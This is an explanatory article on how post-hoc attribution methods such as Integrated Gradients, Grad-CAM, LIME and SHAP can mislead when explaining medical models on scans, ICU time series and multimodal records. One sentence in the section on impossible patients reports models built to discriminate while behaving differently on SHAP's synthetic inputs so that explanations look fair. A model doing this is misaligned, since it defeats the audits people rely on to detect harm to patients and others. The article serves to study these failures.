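# Why post-hoc attribution methods can mislead on complex multimodal and longitudinal medical data

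## What is an attribution explanation, and what would make it correct?

Attribution methods are used to explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, they assign each part of the input (a pixel of a scan, a word of a clinical note, a laboratory value) a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. The scores for one input, laid out over the image or table they refer to, make up an attribution map, also known as a heatmap or saliency map. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. They are of use in medicine because many of the models that process scans and patient records are neural networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and a doctor who has to act on a risk score cannot get a reason for it from the parameters.

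In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained a network to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient in intensive care would go into circulatory failure within the next twelve hours. (They defined failure as blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels.) The input is a table with a row for each of 231 variables, including vital signs, drugs, laboratory values and ventilator settings, and a column for each five-minute step. An attribution map of one prediction is a second table of the same shape, with a score in place of each measurement. In colour, it might show a red streak along the lactate row for the last two hours and a fainter one along the row for blood pressure. Whether the network predicted failure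 because lactate was high and pressure low, as a doctor would naturally conclude, depends on how the scores were computed, and the methods in use compute quite different things.

### How the main methods compute their scores

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the patient's data, *x<sub>i</sub>* for one part of the data, and *f(x)* for the output, say a risk. The oldest recipe for deep image networks is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel and used its size as the score:

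$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. A pixel gets a large score if a small change to it would change the output a lot. The score describes small changes around the patient's actual values, and it can be badly misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero, even though the output depends only on *x*. Similarly, if a model's predicted risk rises with lactate up to some ceiling, lactate would get a score of zero for the sickest patients.

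Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gets round the flat stretch by looking at the whole way up. It needs a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of information (for photographs, often a black image; the choice matters a good deal). One moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's data, computes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the distance covered:

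$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so *x* gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025), for instance, uses 20 steps for a patient's vital signs.

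Grad-CAM works further inside the network. It is a method for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over an image, and whose last such layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score *y* over all *Z* positions of a grid *A<sup>k</sup>*, which gives that grid a weight. They then add up the weighted grids and set everything negative to zero:

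$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Stretching the result to the size of the image produces the familiar soft blob of colour. In the networks they used, the grid measured 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Cutting off the negative values also makes a region that counted against the diagnosis look the same as one that played no part.

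Occlusion scores a patch of an image by taking the model's output with the patch visible and subtracting its output with the patch covered, so it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball" because a ball was still in view. The method is simple and works with any model, but it covers only one place at a time. If a scan shows two metastases and either is enough for the model's prediction, covering one hardly changes the output, and both can score close to zero.

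LIME covers many places at once, at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar pixels, make a large number of copies with random patches greyed out, and run the model on every copy. They then fit a simple linear model *g* to the results, choosing its coefficients to make

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

small. Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of zeros and ones that records which patches it kept, and the weight π<sub>x</sub>(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The coefficients are the scores, and a cap on how many may differ from zero keeps the explanation short. Their medical illustration is a patient with a prediction of flu, where sneezing and headache count for it and the absence of fatigue counts against. They are frank about the limits. If a model labels photographs "retro"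 because of a sepia tint, no pattern of present and absent patches can express that, and if the model curves strongly even close to the patient, a straight-line fit may be a poor description of it.

The last family borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should divide a joint payoff. Treat the features as players who enter a room one by one in random order, and note how far the expected output moves when feature *i* comes in. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With *d* features and *v(S)* for the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known, it is

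$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into SHAP, probably the most popular attribution method for clinical tables, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Since few models accept inputs with missing features, the usual approximation fills in the unknown features with values from other patients, as if the features were independent. The calculation may therefore pair one patient's lactate with another's blood pressure. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, one has to sample or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

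Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and the sampling version of SHAP all amount to fitting a linear model to *f* in some neighbourhood of the patient. The methods differ in which altered versions of the patient's data make up the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error of the fit. This description does not cover Grad-CAM.

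### What the sum guarantees

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share a property that makes them attractive to clinicians: the scores add up.

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \text{reference value}$$

For Integrated Gradients the reference value is the model's output at the baseline, and for SHAP it is the average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the method's appeal. The average risk is 10%, this patient's is 15%, and SHAP accounts for the entire difference of five percentage points as +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

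Many wrong answers also add up. A method that gave all five points to age, for every patient and every model, would pass the same test. Sarpong and Commey point out that, for methods that follow a path from baseline to input, the endpoints fix the total, but its division among the features depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two methods divide the same total differently. The output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, the output changes only when the second feature is added, whichever that is, so each feature gets one half. Both sets of scores sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

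*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up, and linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the scores for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The paper proves that, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing when somebody uses it to infer how the model behaves. This does not make every attribution map worthless, but additivity alone does not prevent the failure.

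The −1 for medication describes how the model's output varies with that entry in the record. The sum does not make this score a causal effect. A doctor who read it as the drug's benefit would be drawing a conclusion about pharmacology from a model that learned only associations.

### Faithful, or merely convincing

An attribution needs to do more than add up to be correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction matters at least as much in medicine, where the person reading an attribution map knows a lot about the disease and usually very little about the model.

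An artificial case shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose a network scores brain scans for tumour, and the hospital that supplied most of the tumour cases also stamped a bright label in the corner of its images. Let *m* be the brightness of the label and *t* that of the tumour, and suppose training has produced

$$f(m,t) = 1-\max(0,\,1-m) + 0.01\,t$$

For a scan with *m* = 2 and *t* = 1, the score is 1.01. Blanking out the label lowers it to 0.01, while blanking out the tumour lowers it only to 1.00, so the network is mainly detecting the label. But the label term has levelled off at *m* = 2, so the plain gradient gives the label 0 and the tumour 0.01. Once the software scales the colours to the largest attribution, the map highlights the tumour and leaves the label's corner dark. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero correctly gives the label 1 and the tumour 0.01. A radiologist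 shown both maps would very likely prefer the misleading gradient map.

Real models take such shortcuts. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a network for detecting pneumonia relied on features of chest X-rays that were specific to the hospital and had nothing to do with the lungs, an example Padmanabhan and colleagues mention.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An expert's outline of the tumour can't serve as the reference either, since an explanation should work when the model is wrong as well as when it is right. Even better performance by users proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when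 the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the better-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights had nothing to do with what the model used.

Medical papers often check only whether an attribution is clinically plausible. *TIMING* (2025), which adapts Integrated Gradients to time series, reports that lactate scores highest for intensive-care patients whose death the model correctly predicted. This agrees with clinical knowledge, and the paper presents it only as a check of coherence. *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging* (Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that identifies tumour types from genetic data. The model's highest-scoring genes all had known roles in cancer, which the paper calls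 "valuable confirmatory evidence" of the system's reliability. This overstates the finding, because such agreement is weak evidence unless one already has grounds to trust the attribution method. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a strange map may come from a bad model or a bad attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which pixels of the leaf scored highly. An evaluation based on outlines of the butterfly would count that as an error, although the network may well have used the leaf.

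There is no list of true scores to check a map against. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest giving up the search for perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular job, given the model and the type of input. A doctor, for example, may only need to know whether the predicted risk would have been much lower with a normal lactate. If the doctor can use the map to accurately answer such questions about the model, the map is correct in the sense that matters.

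### The data

Most of the methods above were first demonstrated on photographs, short texts and small tables. The heart-disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues use for teaching have 11 variables, so a Shapley calculation has 2,048 possible sets, and a laptop can go through them all. A brain scan has far too many inputs for that. The BraTS 2021 collection, which *Differential-UMamba* (2025) uses, holds 1,251 scans of patients with brain tumours. Each scan consists of four MRI sequences, recorded from the same head with different settings: T1, T1 after an injection of contrast agent, T2, and FLAIR. A sequence has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels), or 8,928,000, and the four together have 35.7 million. The grid is regular partly because the organisers resampled every scan to voxels of a single standard size, according to *Attention-gated U-Net model for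 semantic segmentation of brain tumors and feature extraction* (2026), which works with the 2020 edition.

The intensive-care table is smaller but still has 465,696 cells, with 231 variables at 2,016 time points (a week at five-minute intervals). Following one order of entry in the Shapley calculation takes one model run per feature. At a hundredth of a second per run, one order takes well over an hour for the table and about four days for the scan's voxels, and a usable average needs many orders. In practice, people score groups of voxels or whole stretches of time instead, so the map depends on how they define the groups.

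Clinical decisions seldom rest on one kind of data. In a survey that Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues cite, 87% of radiologists said that clinical information significantly affects how they interpret an image. A multimodal model combines several modalities, such as scans, laboratory values and notes, and its designers can join them at different depths:

- Early fusion joins the data before the model proper begins, for instance by stacking the four MRI sequences into one input.
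- Intermediate fusion first turns each modality into a list of numbers, an embedding, with a network of its own, and then joins the embeddings for further processing. The HAIM framework, which Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues describe, does roughly this with images, tables, text and time series. In more than 14,000 test models the combinations beat single modalities by 6 to 30%.
- Late fusion lets a separate model reach a verdict on each modality and combines only the verdicts. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* has one branch for vital signs, another for clinical notes, and a small model on top that weighs the two.

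The depth at which a model fuses its modalities affects how easily its output can be explained. With late fusion, one can at least see how much each branch contributed to the final output, but Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues observe that with early fusion it is hard to tell where and how much each modality contributed.

Longitudinal data are repeated measurements of the same patient, so unlike a single photograph, they can show change over time. To diagnose a heart attack from the blood protein troponin, doctors need at least two measurements, with at least one above the normal range and a rise or fall between them. A level that is high but steady may point to chronic kidney disease instead. Longitudinal data can also miss what happens between measurements. For example, two normal values of the inflammation marker CRP, taken months apart, can come before and after a severe pancreatitis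 in which CRP reached 280 mg/L.

Three features of such data therefore make attribution difficult. Their size rules out exact calculation and leaves any one voxel or cell with almost no effect. Because the data mix modalities, a method has to score a voxel, a word and a potassium level on a single scale. Because the data are recorded over time, the finding may be the difference between two cells, but the map only scores each cell separately.

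## What is the patient's data compared with, and why does it matter?

Most attributions depend on what the patient's data is compared with. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline, occlusion uses a partly covered copy, and SHAP uses data from other patients. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters with a two-input example. Suppose the model's output is the product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input an attribution of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

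A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high usually has a comparison in mind, such as a healthy person of the same age. The software often uses a default comparison that nobody chose for medical reasons.

### When zero is a finding

A black patch is an acceptable way to represent "nothing there" in a photograph, but few values in medical data are as neutral. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black region can be a pneumothorax, where air has leaked into the space around the lung. A potassium level of zero is incompatible with life. If the software standardises the values first, zero means "average", and the average patient in intensive care is quite ill. Blurring a scan removes a small lesion but may leave a large one, and random noise doesn't look like a real scan. The population mean mixes healthy and sick people in whatever proportion the hospital happened to collect them.

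Swallowing tests give the clearest case. In oesophageal manometry, a catheter with pressure sensors records the wave of muscle contraction that carries food down to the stomach. In some disorders the wave is weak or absent, so the disease shows up as low pressure. Suppose a model scores this disorder as

$$f(p) = 1-\frac{p}{80}$$

where *p* is the peak pressure and 80 is a healthy value. A patient with no contraction has *p* = 0 and gets the highest possible score, 1. The slope is −1/80 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients with baseline *p′* gives the pressure an attribution of

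$$(p-p')\times\left(-\frac{1}{80}\right)$$

With a baseline of 0, the attribution is 0. With the healthy baseline of 80, it is (−80) × (−1/80) = 1. If half the patients in the training data had no contraction and the other half had a pressure of 80, the population mean would be 40, and using it as the baseline would give an attribution of one half. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The first attribution is 0 because a baseline of 0 represents the same disease the patient has, so there is no difference in output to attribute.

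A black baseline causes a different problem in a full pressure map, which has thousands of pixels. Every pixel's score contains the factor *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*, so every pixel without pressure gets exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on it. The network may well give an all-black map a low score, because it saw none in training. The attributions must still add up to the full difference between the two maps' scores, so all of it goes to the places where some pressure remains, such as the sphincters at either end of the gullet. The doctor would see working muscle highlighted, but not the area of missing pressure that is the actual finding.

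### A healthy version of the same patient

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, separate two senses in which a disease can be missing from a baseline. Basic missingness requires only that the model's output for the disease be close to neutral. Semantic missingness adds that the baseline must be a realistic input and must stay close to this particular patient. With ℳ for the set of realistic inputs, known as the data manifold, the three conditions are

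$$f(x')\approx 0,\qquad x'\in\mathcal{M},\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 \text{ small}$$

An input outside ℳ is off-manifold, meaning it is unlike any real patient's data, so there is no reason to trust the model's output for it. A black image may meet the first condition but not the second. A real scan of another, healthy person can meet the first two but not the third. The third condition matters because Integrated Gradients also runs the model on every step between the baseline and the patient's data, and an image halfway between two people's anatomies doesn't match any real person's anatomy. A baseline that meets all three conditions is a counterfactual, which represents the same patient without the disease.

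Suppose one had a perfect counterfactual *x*\*, identical to the patient's image outside the diseased pixels. The factor *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>* would then be zero everywhere else, and the whole attribution would fall on the disease. For any other baseline *b*, Geiger and colleagues prove that

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;x^*)\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(\frac{L}{2}\,\|x-x^*\|_2+G\Big)\,\|b-x^*\|_2$$

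Here *L* limits how fast the model's gradient can change from one input to another, and *G* limits the size of the gradient along the paths. The upper limit on the error is therefore proportional to the baseline's distance from the perfect one. A distant baseline can still do well by luck, and for a network with steep gradients the limit may be too high to be useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues also checked the relationship on an artificial task. They pasted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans, so that the untouched scan was the exact counterfactual. The maps got gradually worse as they moved the baseline from that scan towards black.

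Nobody has a healthy version of a real patient's data, so a generative model has to produce one. Geiger and colleagues tried two kinds. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, which they adjusted until the classifier classified the decoded image as normal with 99% confidence. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it, steering towards the healthy class without using the classifier. They compared these baselines with simpler ones on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax and 277 brain MRI images with a tumour. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline of the diseased region, so lower is better.

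| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White image | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 random training images, averaged attributions | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Mean of healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Generated healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

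A generated healthy version does best in every column, but on chest X-rays the margin is small, and plain blurring beats the autoencoder. How well the black and white baselines do seems to depend partly on what the disease looks like. Tumours are mostly bright in the brain images because of the contrast agent, and black does far better than white there. A pneumothorax is dark, and white does slightly better than black. The manometry results do not fit this pattern, perhaps because high pressure everywhere is no healthier than no pressure.

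Even with the best baseline, 60 to 85% of the attribution lies outside the outlined disease. Overlap with an outline also measures only plausibility. Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests too, but the results varied with the value they used to replace the deleted pixels, so they decided not to rely on them. The experiments therefore support the claim that healthy baselines produce maps that look medically better. The claim that these maps are also more faithful rests mostly on the theorem, which assumes that an ideal map shows only the disease.

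That ideal can still produce a misleading map. The network from the previous section mainly detects a hospital's bright label and hardly uses the tumour. If the generated healthy version removes the tumour but keeps the label, the label is the same in the baseline and the patient's scan, so Integrated Gradients gives it 0. The tumour gets 0.01 and is the only thing on the map. The network's output for the supposedly healthy scan is still 1.00, so the baseline fails even basic missingness. Checking the network's output for a baseline before trusting any map computed from it would reveal this problem. A generator guided by the classifier would have to remove the label as well to reach its target, while one guided only by example images might leave it in.

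A generated healthy version can also be a poor one. Geiger and colleagues measured the distance between sets of images in the classifier's internal features. On chest X-rays, the distance was 21 between two halves of the healthy set and 414 between healthy and diseased images. The generated "healthy" images were still 348 (diffusion) and 388 (autoencoder) from the real healthy ones, little closer than the diseased images. The autoencoder did much better on brain MRI, where its images had a distance of 291, compared with 1,240 for the diseased images. When Geiger and colleagues used the raw difference between patient and healthy version as the map, 87 to 97% of it fell outside the outline, which is another sign of imperfect generation. Integrated Gradients partly compensates because it gives little weight to changes that barely affect the model's output.

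### Two measurements of the same thing

SHAP compares the patient with many other people, which avoids the choice of a single baseline but raises the question of which people. The marginal rule fills in the unknown variables from all patients, whatever the known variables are. The conditional rule draws only on patients who match this one on the known variables. With *S* for the set of known variables and *S̄* for the rest, the two rules give

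$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

The rules agree if the variables are independent, but medical variables rarely are. For example, systolic pressure rises and falls with mean arterial pressure, and laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, from creatinine.

The extreme case is a duplicate. Let the model be *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>, and let *x*<sub>2</sub> be an exact copy of *x*<sub>1</sub> that the model ignores. Both are 1 for this patient and average 0 over all patients. The expected output is then:

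| Known variables | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ in the third row because, under the conditional rule, learning *x*<sub>2</sub> reveals *x*<sub>1</sub> and therefore the output. The variables can enter in two orders. Under the marginal rule, *x*<sub>1</sub> adds 1 in both orders, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever variable enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.5, 0.5).

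Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use such a duplicate to argue that only the marginal answer is right. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to find one input's effect is to change it and leave the others alone. An input that the program ignores has no effect and should get zero. SHAP's theory uses conditional values, but its software computed marginal ones as an approximation. They argue that the approximation was correct and that attempts to improve on it are a mistake.

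Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so its marginal value was zero. Its conditional value was nonzero because BMI carries information about waist circumference. This is misleading as an account of the model, but it can be useful to a biologist. In a second experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the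 true 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

A doctor who wants to know whether correcting a mistyped creatinine result would change the prediction needs marginal values. Conditional values suit a doctor who wants to learn about the predicted risk from the creatinine result and everything it implies about the patient. Most SHAP plots are not labeled with which of the two they show.

### Impossible patients

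The marginal rule runs the model on people who cannot exist. It will pair the creatinine of a patient in kidney failure with someone else's normal eGFR, or give a man of 180 cm and 70 kg a BMI of 35, when his height and weight fix it at about 22. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a variable that is the product of two others, so almost any value drawn for it independently will contradict them. Because no such case occurs in the training data, training has not constrained the model's output there, but that output is still included in the average.

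In the duplicate example, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> for every real patient, so the model *g* = 11*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub> gives exactly the same predictions as *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>, and no test on real patients could tell the two apart. But the marginal Shapley values for *g* are 11 and −10, which a doctor would read as two strong factors pulling in opposite directions. These values correctly describe the formula for *g* but are close to useless for explaining why this patient's score is 1. The example is less contrived than it looks, because ordinary regression is known to produce large coefficients of opposite sign when its variables are strongly correlated.

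Someone can also exploit the gap on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Conditional values avoid impossible patients, but they require estimating how every set of variables depends on every other, which means 2<sup>*d*</sup> distributions for *d* variables. The estimates come from another model, which has its own errors. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of values a "catch-22". In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) speed up the estimation with TabPFN, a network that was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and needs no retraining for each set. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most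 of their comparisons and close behind in the others, and it took a fraction of the running time. However, they deliberately kept to small tables. Their simulation had 8 variables, and so 256 sets, while the intensive-care table in the previous section had 231 variables.

Conditional values also depend on which redundant variables are in the table, a second difficulty that better estimation does not remove. Suppose the risk is the product of blood pressure and creatinine, both standardised and independent, and both equal to 1 for this patient. Each gets an attribution of one half. Now add eGFR to the table, treat it as an exact copy of creatinine, and leave the model unchanged. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, blood pressure rises to two thirds, while creatinine and eGFR get one sixth each. Blood pressure gets the credit whenever at least one kidney measurement enters before it, which now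 happens in two thirds of the possible orders instead of half. The kidney measurements' combined share falls from one half to one third because the table now contains the same information twice.

Conditional values also do not always show which of two correlated variables matters more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such variables can simultaneously reflect the model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and order every variable. This result also applies to conditional values when the variables have equal causal effects.

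Marginal Shapley values may be worth using for debugging, even though they involve impossible patients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) supports this with the example of BMI and weight. Marginal values can show which of the two the model actually uses, while conditional values tend to obscure the difference.

### Correlated variables in clinical studies

Some clinical papers overlook this problem. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* describes its SHAP ranking as "invulnerable" to correlation between predictors such as obesity, hypertension and diabetes, because SHAP averages over all orders in which variables can enter. The duplicate above is a counterexample, since both answers there are averages over all orders. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, is more careful and warns that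 SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, or between systolic and mean arterial pressure. "Arbitrarily" is perhaps too strong, because the division follows from the filling-in rule and from how the model happened to spread its weights, but the reader of the plot usually knows neither.

*A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows how the two kinds of value can differ on real patient records. La Cava and colleagues trained a penalised logistic regression to find patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment. Many of the top variables by SHAP, such as the lowest HDL cholesterol on record, had no obvious connection with the condition. When they adjusted the calculation for correlations between the variables, the top of the list made much better clinical sense, with visits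 on four or more blood-pressure drugs ranked near the top. Both rankings came from the same model. They note that the first follows the model's coefficients, while the second reflects the correlations in the data. A clinician choosing by eye would very probably pick the second and think that the model relies mainly on prescriptions.

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to recognise people with a past heart attack among 1,500 participants of UK Biobank, using ten variables, most of them correlated. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked BMI third for one of them and last for two others. For one participant, LIME counted alcohol consumption towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. These differences don't necessarily count against SHAP and LIME,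 because the models may use the variables differently, in which case the explanations should differ. Salih and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with uncorrelated variables, so we can't tell how much of the variation the correlations caused. But the results do show that none of these rankings should be read as a list of risk factors for heart attacks. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning*, a study of blood tests, applies the same limit to its own SHAP and LIME scores and warns against interpreting even their sign physiologically.

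The choice of comparison can also affect how confident people are when they use the scores to make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of the Shapley value to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. Conditional values raised the odds of a more confident decision by 58% compared with no explanation, while marginal values had no clear effect. Neither made decisions reliably more accurate. Only one of the five datasets was medical, on maternal health, so we don't know whether doctors would react the same way.

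## Why do different methods explain the same prediction differently?

Attribution methods can disagree about a prediction even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a hospital runs an infection alarm on two redundant tests, each scored from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive):

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

One positive test is enough to set off the alarm. This patient has two, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0), a patient with two negative tests.

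- **Gradient: 0 and 0.** Near (1, 1) the sum is about 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so the slope is zero in both directions. The scores correctly show that a slightly different result on either test would not change the alarm.
- **Occlusion: 0 and 0.** With the first test set to 0, the output is still *f*(0, 1) = 1, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The same goes for the second test. The alarm would have gone off even if either one of them had been negative.
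- **Integrated Gradients: 0.5 and 0.5.** On the straight line from the baseline both tests equal α, and the output is min(1, 2α). The slope for each test is 1 up to α = ½ and 0 after that, so it averages one half over a distance of 1. The scores divide up the rise in the output as both results go from negative to positive together.
- **Shapley values: 0.5 and 0.5.** If the first test enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second test gets everything. Each score is a test's average contribution over the two orders.

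All eight numbers are correct, but a doctor who saw 0 and 0 might wrongly conclude that neither test had anything to do with the alarm, and one who saw 0.5 and 0.5 might wrongly think that a negative result on one test would have halved the output. Agreement between methods doesn't prevent a misreading here, because the gradient and occlusion both give each test a score of 0, which makes the tests look irrelevant.

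One could also measure what the first test does on its own, *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0), which is 1. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace such differences to interactions, meaning effects of two inputs together that neither has alone. In the alarm, the interaction is

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=1-1-1+0=-1$$

The interaction is negative because the second positive test is redundant. Scoring the test on its own leaves out the interaction and gives 1. The Shapley value includes half of the interaction, giving 1 − ½ = 0.5, and occlusion includes all of it, giving 1 − 1 = 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, when methods fill in missing features in the same way, a weighted sum of interactions accounts for the whole difference between their scores. They identify correlated variables as the other source of disagreement, since correlations affect how missing features are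 filled in.

One remedy is to split patients into groups within which the interactions are weak, then explain each patient by comparison with others in the same group. This makes the methods agree, but it changes whom each patient is compared with. Among patients whose second test is positive, the alarm is always on, so every method gives both tests an attribution of 0. The useful part of the explanation is then the rule that defines the group, which here is a positive second test.

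### Measuring disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which gave the problem its name, reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared the top-ranked features, their order and the signs of their scores.

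The paper turns these habits into measures. If *T<sub>k</sub>(A)* is the set of the *k* features with the largest scores under method *A*, regardless of sign, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

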